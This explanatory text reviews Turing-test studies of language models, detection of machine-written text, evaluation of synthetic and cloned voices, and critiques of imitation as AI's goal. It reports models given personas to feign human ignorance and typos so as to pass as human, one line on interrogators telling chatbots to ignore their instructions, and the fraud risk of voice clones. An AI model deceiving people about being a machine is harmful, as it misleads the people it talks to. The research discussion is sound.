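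The meaning of a percentage also depends on the test's format. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) used the two-party version. People judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, but they judged real people to be human more often. GPT-4's score was therefore below parity, although 54 per cent would have been above parity in the three-party test.

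### The cost of knowing too much

Interrogators who said they judged a witness human because it lacked knowledge were among the most accurate. One wrote that the witness "didn't know something that any AI should know". A witness who can answer every question on chemistry, law and medieval history is easy to identify as a machine, because hardly any human can.

Turing expected a machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic so that questions of that kind would not expose it. A language model can now surpass the average person on many subjects, so it has much more to conceal. Jones and Bergen observe that it has to feign ignorance of whatever most people do not know. Bergen told UC San Diego that the successful models won because they made mistakes as a person would, not because they displayed knowledge.

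The table of win rates shows that the scores have little to do with ability. GPT-4o can write working programs and explain a proof, which ELIZA cannot do, yet their win rates were almost the same. Similarly, in an earlier experiment in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, judges chatted with a person and with GPT-3.5, and identified the machine every time. Questions full of technical terms from chemistry and physics could help expose it, as could its refusal to discuss politics.

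The test can measure improvement at hiding an ability, which is a skill too. A model has to predict what an ordinary person would get wrong, and how. GPT-4.5 did not do this when it was told only to seem human, but it could behave accordingly once the persona described what to do. A later model that didn't need the description would be an improvement, and its win rate without a persona would probably be higher. Getting better at chemistry as well could not raise its win rate and might lower it.

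### Short chats and untrained judges

Several critics thought that Jones and Bergen had made the test too easy. Gary Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, credits the researcher Toby Ord with pointing out that the fine print makes the paper less convincing. Marcus himself objects that a machine that fools many people for a few minutes might not fool a trained judge for hours. He compares GPT-4.5's persona to Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine and was said to have passed the Turing test in 2014. Goostman changed the subject or made a joke when it did not understand, and its supposed age excused the results.

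Marcus also writes that ELIZA beats ChatGPT when ChatGPT has no persona. This is true only of GPT-4o, which ELIZA beat by two points, a difference well within chance. GPT-4.5 without the persona scored 13 points more than ELIZA, although that lead was not statistically significant in either group.

Jones and Bergen answered the complaint about time with the fifteen-minute study. They recruited 205 people on Prolific, who played 396 games and could not end them early. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games and LLaMa 56 per cent, while ELIZA's win rate fell to 17 per cent. GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was barely significant. Interrogators did no better in games with more messages.

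The fifteen-minute study addresses the objection that five minutes is too short, but not the objection that a test should last hours. Jones and Bergen agree that a test lasting an hour or more might be harder to pass. They also have not tested trained judges. They found no consistent link between interrogators' accuracy and how much they claimed to know about language models, but knowing about the models is different from being trained as a judge, and interrogators never learned after a round whether they had been right. Jones and Bergen propose recruiting experts, paying for correct verdicts and letting people practise with feedback.

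Some tactics look promising for such training. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense, or tried to override a chatbot's instructions with the standard trick of telling it to ignore them. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps because the models were trained on so many descriptions of experiences such as being in love. But few interrogators tried the more successful tactics, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

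Later experiments have varied the judges and the setting, mostly on a small scale. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Turing test in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to be harder for a language model. After 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were 17 correct, 16 incorrect and 3 undecided. The model met the passing criterion the researchers had set in advance, but with only 33 decisions, the result is consistent with judges being right anywhere from about 35 to 67 per cent of the time. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people compared real group discussions with ones written by a language model and identified the real ones 61 per cent of the time. Longer discussions did not make them significantly more accurate.

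Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, used judges with a different kind of expertise. They built a system to imitate one of the researchers from ten years of that researcher's private messages, and let the researcher's friends and colleagues question it for up to ten minutes. The judges correctly told the system from the real person in 13 games out of 20. In another ten games, the system competed against friends pretending to be the researcher, and the judges preferred the system in seven. Neither result differs significantly from chance. The design still removes one advantage that GPT-4.5 had, because a system that has to imitate a particular person cannot adopt whichever character strangers find most convincing.

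### Differences that software can find

Even a trained judge may miss differences that are present in the text. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) had programs decide which witness was human from the transcripts of Jones and Bergen's games. They left out short conversations and kept 557 pairs, each with one human and one machine witness. The interrogators had been right in 55 per cent of these games. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, was right in 89 per cent when it saw only the witnesses' messages. Two recent language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, were right in 78 and 76 per cent.

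The persona affected these judges very differently:

| Judge | Correct, machine without persona | Correct, machine with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Human interrogators | 69% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |

GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed. The persona therefore made the machines much more convincing to people, and to language models acting as judges, without removing the statistical traces that GPTZero detects. Most interrogators took the machine for the human, but their conversations contained enough evidence to identify it most of the time. When GPTZero classified the witnesses one at a time, it was right in 77 per cent of cases. By the formula for the best possible judge, the distance between human and machine behaviour was therefore at least about 0.55, where a perfect imitator would have 0.

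GPTZero was right in only 59 per cent of the games with ELIZA, which the two language models recognised every time. ELIZA builds its sentences from rules, so they lack the statistical pattern of a language model's text. GPTZero therefore seems to detect the output of language models rather than non-human behaviour in general. Hager and colleagues add that the best judges were newer than the witnesses and may have come across similar text in training. Older judges did no better than people. GPT-4 was right in 48 per cent of the pairs and GPT-3.5 in 40 per cent, much as Rathi and colleagues found in 2024. These results may not carry over to more recent witnesses.

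In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) studied why people miss the evidence, using more than 3,800 human judges. They asked people and OpenAI's models to explain the behaviour of characters in short stories, and kept only correct answers so that nobody could identify the author by a mistake in reasoning. Each judge then saw one human and one machine answer to the same question and had to pick either the human's or the machine's.

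A simple statistical model using features such as length, punctuation and typos could tell human answers from GPT-4's with 98 per cent accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5 per cent. GPT-5's answers were thus somewhat closer to human ones but still easy to tell apart. Human judges' ability to pick out the human answer fell much more, from 1.10 with GPT-4 to 0.27 with GPT-5 on a scale where 0 means guessing. GPT-5 scored 2.01 when judging the same kind of pairs.

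Zhao and colleagues think that judges were using an outdated clue. GPT-4 wrote longer answers than people did, so judges had good reason to be suspicious of length. Length no longer distinguished GPT-5's answers, which instead had denser punctuation and fewer typos than people's, but many judges still went by length and paid little attention to the newer clues. People who often used chatbots were better at picking out the machine's answer and relied more on the newer clues. In the live games, however, experience with chatbots made no consistent difference.

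In this experiment, typos did turn out to be a sign of a human author. Interrogators are right to trust them when a model writes in its ordinary way, but they become unreliable when someone tells the model to write like a teenager, as Jones and Bergen did.

Giving a model a character does not always make its writing harder for a program to tell from a person's. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine openly available models, most of them small, write replies to social media posts in the style of particular users. They trained a program to separate these replies from real ones, and it was at least 85 per cent accurate for every model. Giving the models a description of the user's personality made almost no difference. Ten examples of the user's own writing helped more, as did relevant passages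 from earlier posts, and the best combinations mostly brought the program's accuracy down to between 75 and 85 per cent. Some differences persisted, including in emotional tone. These comparisons used no human judges, so they do not show whether people would have noticed the differences.

The researchers then had each model write 20 replies to a post and kept the one that another program was most likely to mistake for a human's. This usually lowered the detector's accuracy by a further 5 to 10 percentage points, though never to 50 per cent. But the replies chosen for seeming human were further in meaning from what the user had really written than those the same models had written with only a description of the user. When Pagan and colleagues instead chose the reply closest in meaning, the detector often caught it about as easily as before. The two methods chose the same reply in only 5 to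 10 per cent of cases, compared with the 5 per cent expected from picking at random.

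## Synthetic voices at and beyond the human standard

Several years before GPT-4.5 beat human witnesses in text, speech researchers were claiming that their synthetic voices matched recordings of real people, and some have since claimed to do better than the recordings. Hernández-Orallo puts realistic voice synthesis in the ceiling category, so it is not obvious how a machine could sound more natural than a person. The way listeners give their ratings is part of the explanation.

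### How listeners rate speech

A text-to-speech system reads text aloud. Besides the MOS, for which listeners rate clips one at a time, the common test is a side-by-side comparison. A listener hears two versions of the same sentence, often a synthetic one and a recording, and rates how much better or worse one is than the other, for instance from −3 to 3. The average of these ratings is the *comparative mean opinion score* (CMOS), which is 0 if listeners have no preference overall. Trofimenko, Kocharyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks for Text-to-Speech Evaluation*, describe the two methods as the gold standards in practice, although both are slow, expensive and open to the raters' biases.

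Listeners detect smaller differences when they compare clips side by side than when they rate them one at a time. In *NaturalSpeech*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested four earlier systems both ways, using 50 sentences and 20 judges. The best of the four, VITS, had a MOS of 4.49 against 4.52 for recordings of a real speaker, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Side by side, however, the judges preferred the recordings by a highly significant 0.19. A listener who hears one clip at a time has nothing to compare it with, and so may give two slightly different clips the same mark. Trofimenko and colleagues report that when the MOS of two clips differs by less than 0.3, raters agree on which is better only slightly more often than chance.

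A MOS from one test also cannot be compared with one from another. In *StyleTTS 2*, Li, Han and colleagues (2023) tested their own system and VITS on LJSpeech, the same recordings that Tan and colleagues had used. LJSpeech contains about 24 hours of one woman reading audiobooks.

| Voice | MOS in Tan and colleagues' test | MOS in the StyleTTS 2 test |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings of the reader | 4.52 | 3.81 |
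| VITS | 4.49 | 3.34 |
| StyleTTS 2 | not tested | 3.83 |

Listeners who heard both systems rated StyleTTS 2 half a point higher than VITS, but comparing VITS's score from the first test with StyleTTS 2's from the second would make VITS look much better. VITS's score fell between the tests. This may be partly because the two teams used different copies of it, but the score for the recordings of the reader also fell, by 0.7.

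Some raters are more generous than others. Trofimenko and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the rater's average from each mark and dividing by the rater's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rater's marks are spread. If one rater gives two clips a 4 and a 5 and another gives them a 2 and a 3, the corrected marks are identical. But the correction cannot remove the influence of the other clips in the test, so a fairly good voice may get a 5 among robotic voices and a 3 among studio recordings.

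In *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025), a guide for reviewers of speech synthesis papers, Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues advise researchers to include rival systems in their own listening tests instead of quoting old scores. They also say there is abundant evidence that the basic MOS test, in which listeners rate isolated sentences for naturalness, has become saturated. The best systems now score so close together that the test hardly separates them.

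Saturation of this kind does not show that the systems sound as human as possible. The test of VITS found no difference with one method and a clear difference with another, so the limit was in the method. Cooper and colleagues suggest direct comparisons, harder texts, and clips chosen to bring out differences between systems. They also mention an audience response system, in which researchers count listeners' clicks.

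Cooper and colleagues also complain that "naturalness" is underspecified. Listeners' impressions of it depend on the context and on their own taste, including whether they like the speaker. Researchers often report a naturalness score after asking listeners a question worded differently, so Cooper and colleagues want every paper to state the question.

### From "human-level" to better than the recording

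Tan and colleagues defined a system as having *human-level quality* on a set of sentences if its quality scores do not differ significantly from those of human recordings of the same sentences. They required side-by-side comparison, at least 50 sentences, and more than 20 native-speaking judges. Their own system, NaturalSpeech, had a CMOS of −0.01 against the LJSpeech recordings, and a MOS of 4.56 against 4.58 for the recordings. They called it the first system to show no significant difference from the recordings in that collection, but said they did not mean that it could surpass or replace people.

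Later systems went further. *NaturalSpeech 2* (2023) described a system that was about level with the recordings in LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. Listeners preferred it to the recordings in VCTK, in which about 110 people with various accents read separate sentences. StyleTTS 2 matched the recordings in VCTK and beat the reader recorded in LJSpeech. In *VALL-E 2* (2024), Chen, Liu and colleagues claimed "human parity" for a system that did a harder task, speaking in a stranger's voice after hearing a short sample of it.

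| System | Recordings it was compared with | Listeners' preference for the synthetic voice (CMOS) |
|---|---|---|
| NaturalSpeech | LJSpeech | −0.01 |
| NaturalSpeech 2 | LibriSpeech | −0.04 |
| NaturalSpeech 2 | VCTK | +0.30 |
| StyleTTS 2 | LJSpeech | +0.28 |
| StyleTTS 2 | VCTK | −0.02 |
| VALL-E 2 | LibriSpeech | +0.03 |

These teams did not all define human level in the same way. For Tan and colleagues it meant finding no significant difference, which is easier with fewer listeners because small tests can miss real differences. Their minimum test sizes guard against this to some extent, but Cooper and colleagues still advise reviewers to be cautious about claims of equivalence based on finding no difference. Chen and colleagues instead required their system to score higher than the recordings on naturalness, similarity to the speaker, and accuracy as measured by a speech recogniser.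 Its average lead in naturalness was 0.033 on a scale from −3 to 3, across 40 test sentences. If the synthetic and real voices had been exactly alike, the average would still have been above zero about half the time by chance.

StyleTTS 2's lead on LJSpeech is better evidence of a real preference. If listeners had no preference, a result that extreme would occur by chance only about once in fifty tests. The preference was slight, however, averaging 0.28 on a scale from −6 to 6. Raters would produce that average if they marked the synthetic version one point better in 28 per cent of comparisons and called the rest equal.

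The results also do not fit on a single scale. Listeners rated NaturalSpeech level with the recordings and StyleTTS 2 0.28 above them, so StyleTTS 2 should have beaten NaturalSpeech by roughly 0.3. In a direct comparison, it won by 1.07. Perhaps the listeners in the StyleTTS 2 study were more critical than Tan and colleagues' listeners, or the test sentences suited StyleTTS 2. Either way, "level with recordings" describes the ratings of one group of listeners for one set of clips, and another group might have easily told NaturalSpeech from the recordings.

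### What "more natural than a recording" can mean

The naturalness score in the StyleTTS 2 experiment was meant to measure human-likeness. The questionnaire reproduced in *Computational Narrative Understanding for Expressive Text-to-Speech* (2025) defines naturalness the same way in its question, which begins "How natural (i.e human-sounding) is this recording?" Listeners who take this literally are judging likeness, and it is odd for a machine to score higher than a person. But the answers range from one that begins with "Bad" to "Excellent, completely natural speech", so listeners may reasonably use the scale to rate how good a clip is.

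In the StyleTTS 2 test, recordings of a real woman scored only 3.81 out of 5, so listeners were not reserving the top mark for real people. This left more than a point on the scale above the human reference, and a synthetic voice could score higher than the recordings in several ways.

A synthetic voice might surpass human readers by making fewer mistakes. *Beyond Naturalness* (Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues, 2026) divides naturalness into ten properties, and three linguists marked 860 synthetic clips for them. Most of the properties concern things that a human reader can also get wrong, such as stressing the wrong syllable, pausing in the wrong place, speaking too fast, or sounding cheerful about a death. Only one, called human plausibility, concerns whether a human body could have produced the sound. A machine that reads a difficult sentence without a slip could beat a tired narrator on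 nine of the properties and equal him on the tenth, which would make it a better reader without making it more human.

The linguists marked each property as either faultless or not, so this scheme cannot record further improvement once there are no faults left. They also agreed much more about some properties than others. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.82 for syllable stress but only 0.46 for expressiveness. A single score for naturalness combines faults that experts can identify reliably with qualities they often disagree about.

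A machine might also gain from the way experimenters prepare the clips. Li, Han and colleagues suggest that the LJSpeech recordings scored worse because they are fragments of audiobooks. A narrator who lowers her voice at the end of a scene sounds strange when listeners hear that sentence alone. They point out that StyleTTS 2 had no such lead on VCTK, where the sentences were never part of a story. But NaturalSpeech 2 had no lead over the audiobook readings of LibriSpeech and a clear one on VCTK. Missing context may therefore explain the first result, but it cannot explain in general why listeners prefer synthetic voices. Li, Han and colleagues also suggest that people vary more than the machine from one clip to the next, and that listeners may mark them down for it.

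A third possibility is that the machine comes closer than real speakers do to listeners' idea of a human voice. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent theory that people judge how natural a voice is by how far it departs from a typical human voice. Most real speakers depart from it somewhat, because they have a cold, a lisp or an unusual accent. A synthetic voice close to the average of many speakers could therefore seem more natural than most individuals. Ratings would still have a ceiling, but it would be set by the typical voice listeners imagine instead of by the average score of real people. A text model with the right persona could win more than half its games in the same way.

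Listeners in the VALL-E 2 experiment heard a sample of a person's voice and rated from 1 to 5 how similar another clip was to it. On average, they rated VALL-E 2's imitations as more similar (4.61) than other recordings of the same person (4.13).

VALL-E 2 probably scored higher than the real speaker because listeners were comparing clips rather than people. The system imitates the manner of the sample it is given, and its predecessor already preserved a sample's emotion and background sound as well as the voice. The real speaker may well have used a different tone when reading another sentence from the book. Parity on this test is 4.13, the score for real recordings of the same person, and the extra half point measures how closely the system copied one clip.

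Speaker-recognition software gave the opposite result. On a scale from −1 to 1, two recordings of the same person scored 0.78 for similarity, while a recording and VALL-E 2's imitation scored 0.64. As with GPTZero and the transcripts of Turing tests, the software could detect a difference that human judges did not hold against the machine.

### Cloned voices and hyperrealism

Lavan and colleagues tested whether synthetic voices can sound more human than people do. Researchers had already reported this effect, which they call *hyperrealism*, for pictures of faces. Viewers judged some AI-generated faces to be real more often than they did photographs of real people.

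They took 40 speakers from VCTK and used a commercial program from ElevenLabs to clone each voice from about four minutes of speech. They also used it to generate 40 new voices of the same sexes and accents. In each of two experiments, 50 listeners heard the real voices mixed with one of the synthetic sets. The listeners rated how real each voice sounded from 0 to 100, and then said whether it came from a person or an AI. In a pilot study, it had made little difference whether the scale ran from "not real" to "real" or from "sounds AI-generated" to "sounds human".

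The clones could sound as real as the human voices, and listeners had difficulty telling them apart, but neither kind of synthetic voice sounded more real than the human voices. Lavan and colleagues had predicted that the clones were the most likely to sound more real. The result fits the view that synthetic voices beat recordings in naturalness tests because they read better or the recorded clips are worse, and that this lead disappears when listeners are asked directly whether the voice is real. It doesn't prove that view, because the systems and listeners were different from those in the naturalness tests.

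Lavan and colleagues also removed breaths, clicks, stutters and hesitations from every clip, real and cloned, to compare ideal examples of both kinds. The clones therefore equalled people reading a set sentence, without the breaths that could have identified them as human. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* describes a study that cloned the voices of 220 speakers and included their unscripted answers, which are closer to ordinary talk.

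### A Turing test for spoken conversation

Reading one sentence aloud is a small part of what people do with their voices. *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems that listen to a person and answer in speech, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Chinese assistants. In a studio, 28 people from ten countries and regions talked with the systems in English or Chinese, usually for 20 to 60 seconds. For comparison, the study also used conversations between two people, and scripted dialogues in which text-to-speech programs read both parts.

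They then turned the test into an online game. Players listened to a dialogue, decided whether the second speaker was a human or a machine, and earned points for being right. By September 2025, 397 people had made 2,968 judgements. Players judged the nine systems to be human in 7 to 31 per cent of cases, and real people to be human in 87 per cent of cases in English and 70 per cent in Chinese.

Players in Li and colleagues' test heard one dialogue at a time and could judge every speaker human. A perfect imitator would therefore have been judged human as often as real people were, which was 87 per cent of the time in English and 70 per cent in Chinese. Li and colleagues write that a score above 50 per cent would suggest that listeners could not tell a system from a person, but that is true in the three-party test, not in this one.

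The difference matters for a system that does fairly well. Suppose players judge real people to be human in a share *h* of cases and a machine in a share *m*, and that half the speakers they hear are machines. They are right about the people with probability *h* and about the machine with probability 1 − *m*, so

share of correct verdicts = ½*h* + ½(1 − *m*) = ½ + ½(*h* − *m*).

If an English-speaking system scored exactly 50 per cent, players would be right in 68.5 per cent of cases, well above chance. The formula has the same form as the one for the best possible judge, and the distance between human and machine behaviour is at least *h* − *m*. If suspicious players believed only 40 per cent of real people, a perfect imitator would also score 40 per cent and fall below Li and colleagues' threshold.

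No system came close by either standard. The most convincing one fell 39 percentage points short of the Chinese figure for real people, which was the lower of the two.

The experiment made the machines harder to detect in some ways, because it removed clues that a live conversation would provide. Players heard recordings, so they could not ask questions or try to talk over the system. Li and colleagues had noticed that people in the existing recordings of human conversation often interrupt each other, which many of the systems cannot imitate, so they left out many of those dialogues. They also evened out the pauses between speakers, which hid any delay in a system's replies, and discarded conversations in which a system said it was a machine.

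To find out what revealed the systems as machines, Li and colleagues had people rate the dialogues on 18 features. The systems were close to human level at remembering what had been said, keeping to the point and pronouncing words correctly. They did badly on rhythm and stress, which were too regular, and on emotion. They seldom said "um", hedged or breathed audibly, and they agreed with everything and thanked people too much.

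Some of these are faults in any speaker, since flat intonation makes speech dull and constant flattery is tiresome. Others are faults only if the aim is to pass for a person. Saying "um" doesn't help someone who asks for a train time, but a system has to add hesitations to score better on this test, much as a text model has to make typos and feign ignorance of chemistry. Lavan and colleagues had removed hesitations and breaths, which may be one reason their clones did so much better.

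The scripted dialogues suggest that the sound of the voice was only part of the reason players could recognise machines. Players correctly identified the text-to-speech programs as machines in 64 per cent of cases and the conversational systems in 84 per cent. The text-to-speech programs read from scripts, some of which repeated what real people had said, while the conversational systems had to generate their own words and reactions.

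Listeners are changing too. Players who knew AI best were right 79 per cent of the time, and those who knew it least were right 64 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues expect the test to become harder to pass as more people get used to talking machines. An unchanged system would then score lower each year, which could not happen on a test with a fixed answer key.

They also tried nine existing AI models as judges. These averaged 45 per cent, against 73 per cent for people, and several classified nearly everything as human. A model Li and colleagues trained on the 18 features was right 96 per cent of the time. The systems thus left enough evidence to identify them almost every time, though the general-purpose models did not reliably detect it.

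### Words understood

A listening test can measure progress beyond the human voice if listeners report what they heard instead of rating it. The simplest measure of this kind is *intelligibility*, or how many of the words listeners hear correctly. A person's reading of the same script can serve as the human reference, but a machine can score higher because listeners' answers are checked against the script itself.

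Engineers often test synthetic speech with a speech recogniser instead of human listeners. They count the words the recogniser gets wrong (S), misses (D) or adds (I), and divide the total by the number of words in the script (N) to get the *word error rate*, (S + D + I) / N. On LibriSpeech, the recogniser that Chen and colleagues used had an error rate of 1.6 per cent with the human readers and 1.5 per cent with VALL-E 2. When VALL-E 2 made five attempts at each sentence and kept the best, the rate fell as low as 0.6 per cent.

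Choosing the best of five is fair in itself, because a text-to-speech system always has the text it is meant to speak and can check its output against it. But Chen and colleagues chose partly by word error rate, which they also reported as a result, so some of the gain may be specific to the recogniser they used. Some of the readers' 1.6 per cent error rate may likewise come from words that they spoke correctly and the recogniser transcribed wrongly. On VCTK, which has many accents, a single attempt by VALL-E 2 after a three-second sample had an error rate of 0.9 per cent, against 0.3 per cent for the real speakers. The lead over people therefore depended on the material, but the measure gives a clear meaning to either side being ahead.

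In a quiet room, listeners mishear almost no words from either people or good synthetic voices, and an error rate cannot fall below zero. Testers can instead add noise until listeners catch only half the words, then compare voices by the noise level at which this happens. This scale is not capped at human performance, because listeners might understand a synthetic voice in noise that would drown out any person speaking at the same volume.

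The Hurricane Challenge, which Martin Cooke and colleagues organised in 2013, compared recorded or synthetic speech that research groups had altered to make it easier to understand in noise without making it louder overall. The best altered recordings were as intelligible as ordinary speech would be if it were about 5 decibels louder, which takes roughly three times the power. Such methods typically move energy into the frequencies that carry consonants and raise the quiet parts of a word relative to the loud ones.

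That result put processed speech ahead of an ordinary reading, but people raise their voices and articulate more clearly when they talk in a noisy place. A fair comparison with the best that people can do would use speech of that kind, although this would only raise the standard that processed speech has to beat.

Synthetic voices can also exceed the human standard in speed. Many blind people set their screen readers to talk two or three times as fast as anyone does in conversation, and with practice they follow the speech easily. Some prefer older, robotic voices because these stay clear at high speed. A tester could measure the fastest rate at which a listener still answers questions about the text correctly. No person can read aloud that fast, so a test of realism cannot show which of two voices is better at that speed.

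Neither measure covers everything that people want from a voice. A voice designed to be heard over the noise of a railway station might be unbearable for an entire novel. Cooper and colleagues recommend starting from the intended use, and criticise the habit of testing general-purpose speech with no use in mind. They say that if a system is for language learners, learners should be among the listeners. Such a system might be scored by how many new words the learners can recognise afterwards, and a navigation system by how many drivers take the right turning.

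Bamgbose and colleagues found that automatic substitutes for listeners did not reliably catch the range of faults that the linguists heard either. They tested four programs that predict MOS and four AI models that judge audio, using clips to which they had deliberately added faults. The predictors responded mostly to changes in the sound itself, and the AI judges to some errors in individual words.

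### Whether machines should sound like people

If a voice can be easy to understand without sounding human, whether it should sound human is a separate question. In *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan argue that it should not, so that people can tell when they are talking to a machine. They propose a simple technical way to mark such voices.

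The mark comes from a ring modulator, a device that film and television producers once used to make actors sound like robots. It multiplies the sound of the voice by a steady low tone, which replaces each frequency in the voice with two others, one higher and one lower by the frequency of the tone. With a tone of 50 hertz, a component at 200 hertz becomes two, at 150 and 250 hertz. The effect is easy to add during a live conversation, and Schneier and Raghavan say it leaves the words intelligible. Most listeners would need no explanation, because they already know the sound from fiction.

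The case for human-sounding voices is strongest when the voice belongs to the person using it. Lavan and colleagues mention people who have lost the ability to speak and can use a device that talks in a copy of their own voice. Chen and colleagues have similar patients in mind, such as those with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles. The device is meant to sound like one particular person, so that person is the right human reference, and a compulsory robotic tone would defeat its purpose. The words are also the patient's own, so a listener who believes that a person is speaking is right about where they come from. Schneier and Raghavan's argument is about machines that generate their own words, and a rule could distinguish these from devices that speak for a patient.

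Listeners' preferences are a weaker reason. Several earlier studies that Lavan and colleagues cite found that people liked or trusted human voices more than synthetic ones, which gives a company a motive to make its assistant sound human. In their own experiments, listeners found both kinds of AI-generated voice more dominant than the human ones, and some of the AI-generated voices more trustworthy. A voice that sounds trustworthy may make an honest service more pleasant, but it may also help someone commit fraud, and Lavan and colleagues warn of both fraud and misinformation.

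The main practical weakness of the proposal is that fraudsters would not add the robotic tone. If all legitimate synthetic voices carried it, people might become less suspicious of a cloned voice without it. The tone would still prevent confusion in the far more common case where a company has no wish to deceive anyone. It would not suit Daisy, an AI character that the telephone company O2 built to waste telephone scammers' time, because she is useful only as long as they believe she is human.

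A voice built to Schneier and Raghavan's design should score as low as possible on a Turing test, because listeners are meant to recognise it at once as a machine. Engineers could keep making its words clearer in traffic or easier to follow when it speaks fast, but a score for how human it sounds would not reflect that progress.

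## Whether imitating people is the right goal

The robotic voice that Schneier and Raghavan propose is one case where engineers might do better not to imitate people. Some critics of the Turing test go further and argue that imitation was always the wrong goal for AI. They make three claims that are easy to confuse: that likeness to people is a poor definition of intelligence, that it is a poor target for research, and that achieving it would make society worse off. These claims need different evidence, because a definition can be wrong even if the researchers who follow it build useful machines, and an intelligent machine can still do harm by posing as a person.

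### Birds and aeroplanes

*Turing Test Considered Harmful* (Hayes and Ford, 1995) compares AI research with the early history of flight. For centuries, inventors tried to build machines that flew like birds. They gave them beaks and flapping wings, an idea that still appeared in a 1911 textbook on aircraft design. Hayes and Ford think this was sensible at first, because birds were the only example anyone had, nobody knew how they stayed up, and the beak might have been essential for stability.

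On their account, progress came when engineers set themselves goals they could state without mentioning birds. The Wright brothers worked separately on lift, steering, sideways stability and the ratio of power to weight, using unbirdlike equipment such as box kites and launching catapults. Experiments with artificial wings also led to the idea of the aerofoil, the wing shape that produces lift. People could recognise a gull's wing as an aerofoil only after they had this idea.

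Their case against imitation rests on five premises.

1. When people hardly understand an ability and have only one example of it, copying everything about the example is a reasonable way to start.
2. The example has some features that produce the ability and many that have nothing to do with it.
3. A test of likeness penalises a machine for lacking features of either kind.
4. Engineers who want to pass the test therefore have to work on irrelevant features, and to reject or disguise machines that have the ability in another form.
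5. Researchers now know enough about thinking to set goals for it that do not mention people.

Hayes and Ford conclude that AI should give up the Turing test as a goal. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig also compare AI with aeronautics in their widely used textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, remarking that no aeronautics text defines the field's goal as building a machine so like a pigeon that it fools other pigeons. In their version, pigeons judge an imitation of their own species, as human interrogators do in the Turing test.

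In 1900, however, Wilbur Wright wrote that buzzards seemed to regain their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and the brothers also controlled their aircraft by twisting its wings. Hayes and Ford accept that engineers still get ideas from birds, but they object to using birds as the standard of success. The Wrights didn't use that standard. They judged their wing by whether it kept the machine level.

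The same distinction applies to language models. Engineers train them largely by having them predict text that people wrote, but judge them mostly by how well they write programs or answer questions. Because imitation is only the training method, the models' success doesn't show that likeness to people is a good goal. Whether training them this way limits what they can do is a separate question.

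### The seagull test

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, had already told a similar parable. On a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls, two philosophers try to define flight. They reject moving through the air, because a thrown pebble does that, and staying up, because clouds do that, so they settle for a test. They will watch a seagull and a supposed flying machine on two radar screens and run any experiments they like. If they can never tell which is which, they will certify that the machine can fly. If the machine fails the test, they will draw no conclusion about whether it can fly.

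The test rightly excludes bullets and soap bubbles, but helicopters, jets, bats and albatrosses would also fail it, and perhaps only seagulls from that island would pass. French concludes that it is a test for flight as practised by a Nordic seagull, and that the Turing test is likewise a test for intelligence as practised by human beings. He agrees with Turing that anything that passed would be intelligent, but objects that we can learn almost nothing from the test about intelligence in general.

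Gary Fostel argued in a short 1993 article, *The Turing Test Is for the Birds*, that the test measures humanity rather than intelligence. Jones and Bergen (2025) accept this criticism in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, the first version of their paper on GPT-4.5.

French supports the charge with questions he calls *subcognitive*, because the answers depend on associations people are not aware of. Before the test, the interrogator asks a sample of people to rate things from 0 to 10, such as "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, or dry leaves as a hiding place. She then puts the same questions to both witnesses and decides that the one whose ratings are closer to the sample's average is the human. "Flugblogs" is a terrible name for a cereal, French suggests, because it brings to mind "ugly" and "blob", while "Flugly" would be quite a good name for a teddy bear. No dictionary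 contains either word, so a machine can't look up the answer. He thought that only something that had lived in the world as people do would have the right associations.

Such associations can depend on things that have nothing to do with intelligence. French imagines a person whose eyes are on their knees. Riding a bicycle, crawling and wearing long trousers would all be different for this person, who would therefore form different associations. A thorough interrogator could eventually detect the difference from the person's answers.

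In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, Peter Turney agreed with French that an intelligent machine might fail the test, but disagreed that a machine needs a body and a human life to answer these questions. He showed that a simple statistical analysis of a large collection of text could produce answers that seemed human. Today's language models learn far more from much larger collections, so French's prediction about what could pass now looks doubtful. GPT-4.5's result does not refute it, because the interrogators had only five minutes and no survey results to compare the answers with. French's point about definition still holds even if his prediction was wrong. A machine may be able to learn how people rate dry leaves, but it doesn't have to share their opinion to be intelligent.

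### Where the comparison with flight breaks down

The seagull test looks absurd because anyone can see that helicopters fly, and an engineer can measure a helicopter's height, speed and load without comparing it to a bird. There is no such measure of intelligence in general. People agree that dogs are more intelligent than spiders, but could not say by how much or in what unit. French himself suggests that philosophers of AI may need a theory of intelligence more than a test.

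Turing was therefore in much the same position as the islanders, who had one agreed example and no definition. *Passed the Turing Test* defends him on these grounds. Little was known about human intelligence in 1950, and Turing expected this to remain true for some time, so it is not surprising that people would judge machines by the tasks they could perform. This is a good reason to test machines on tasks, but it doesn't follow that machines should perform them as people do.

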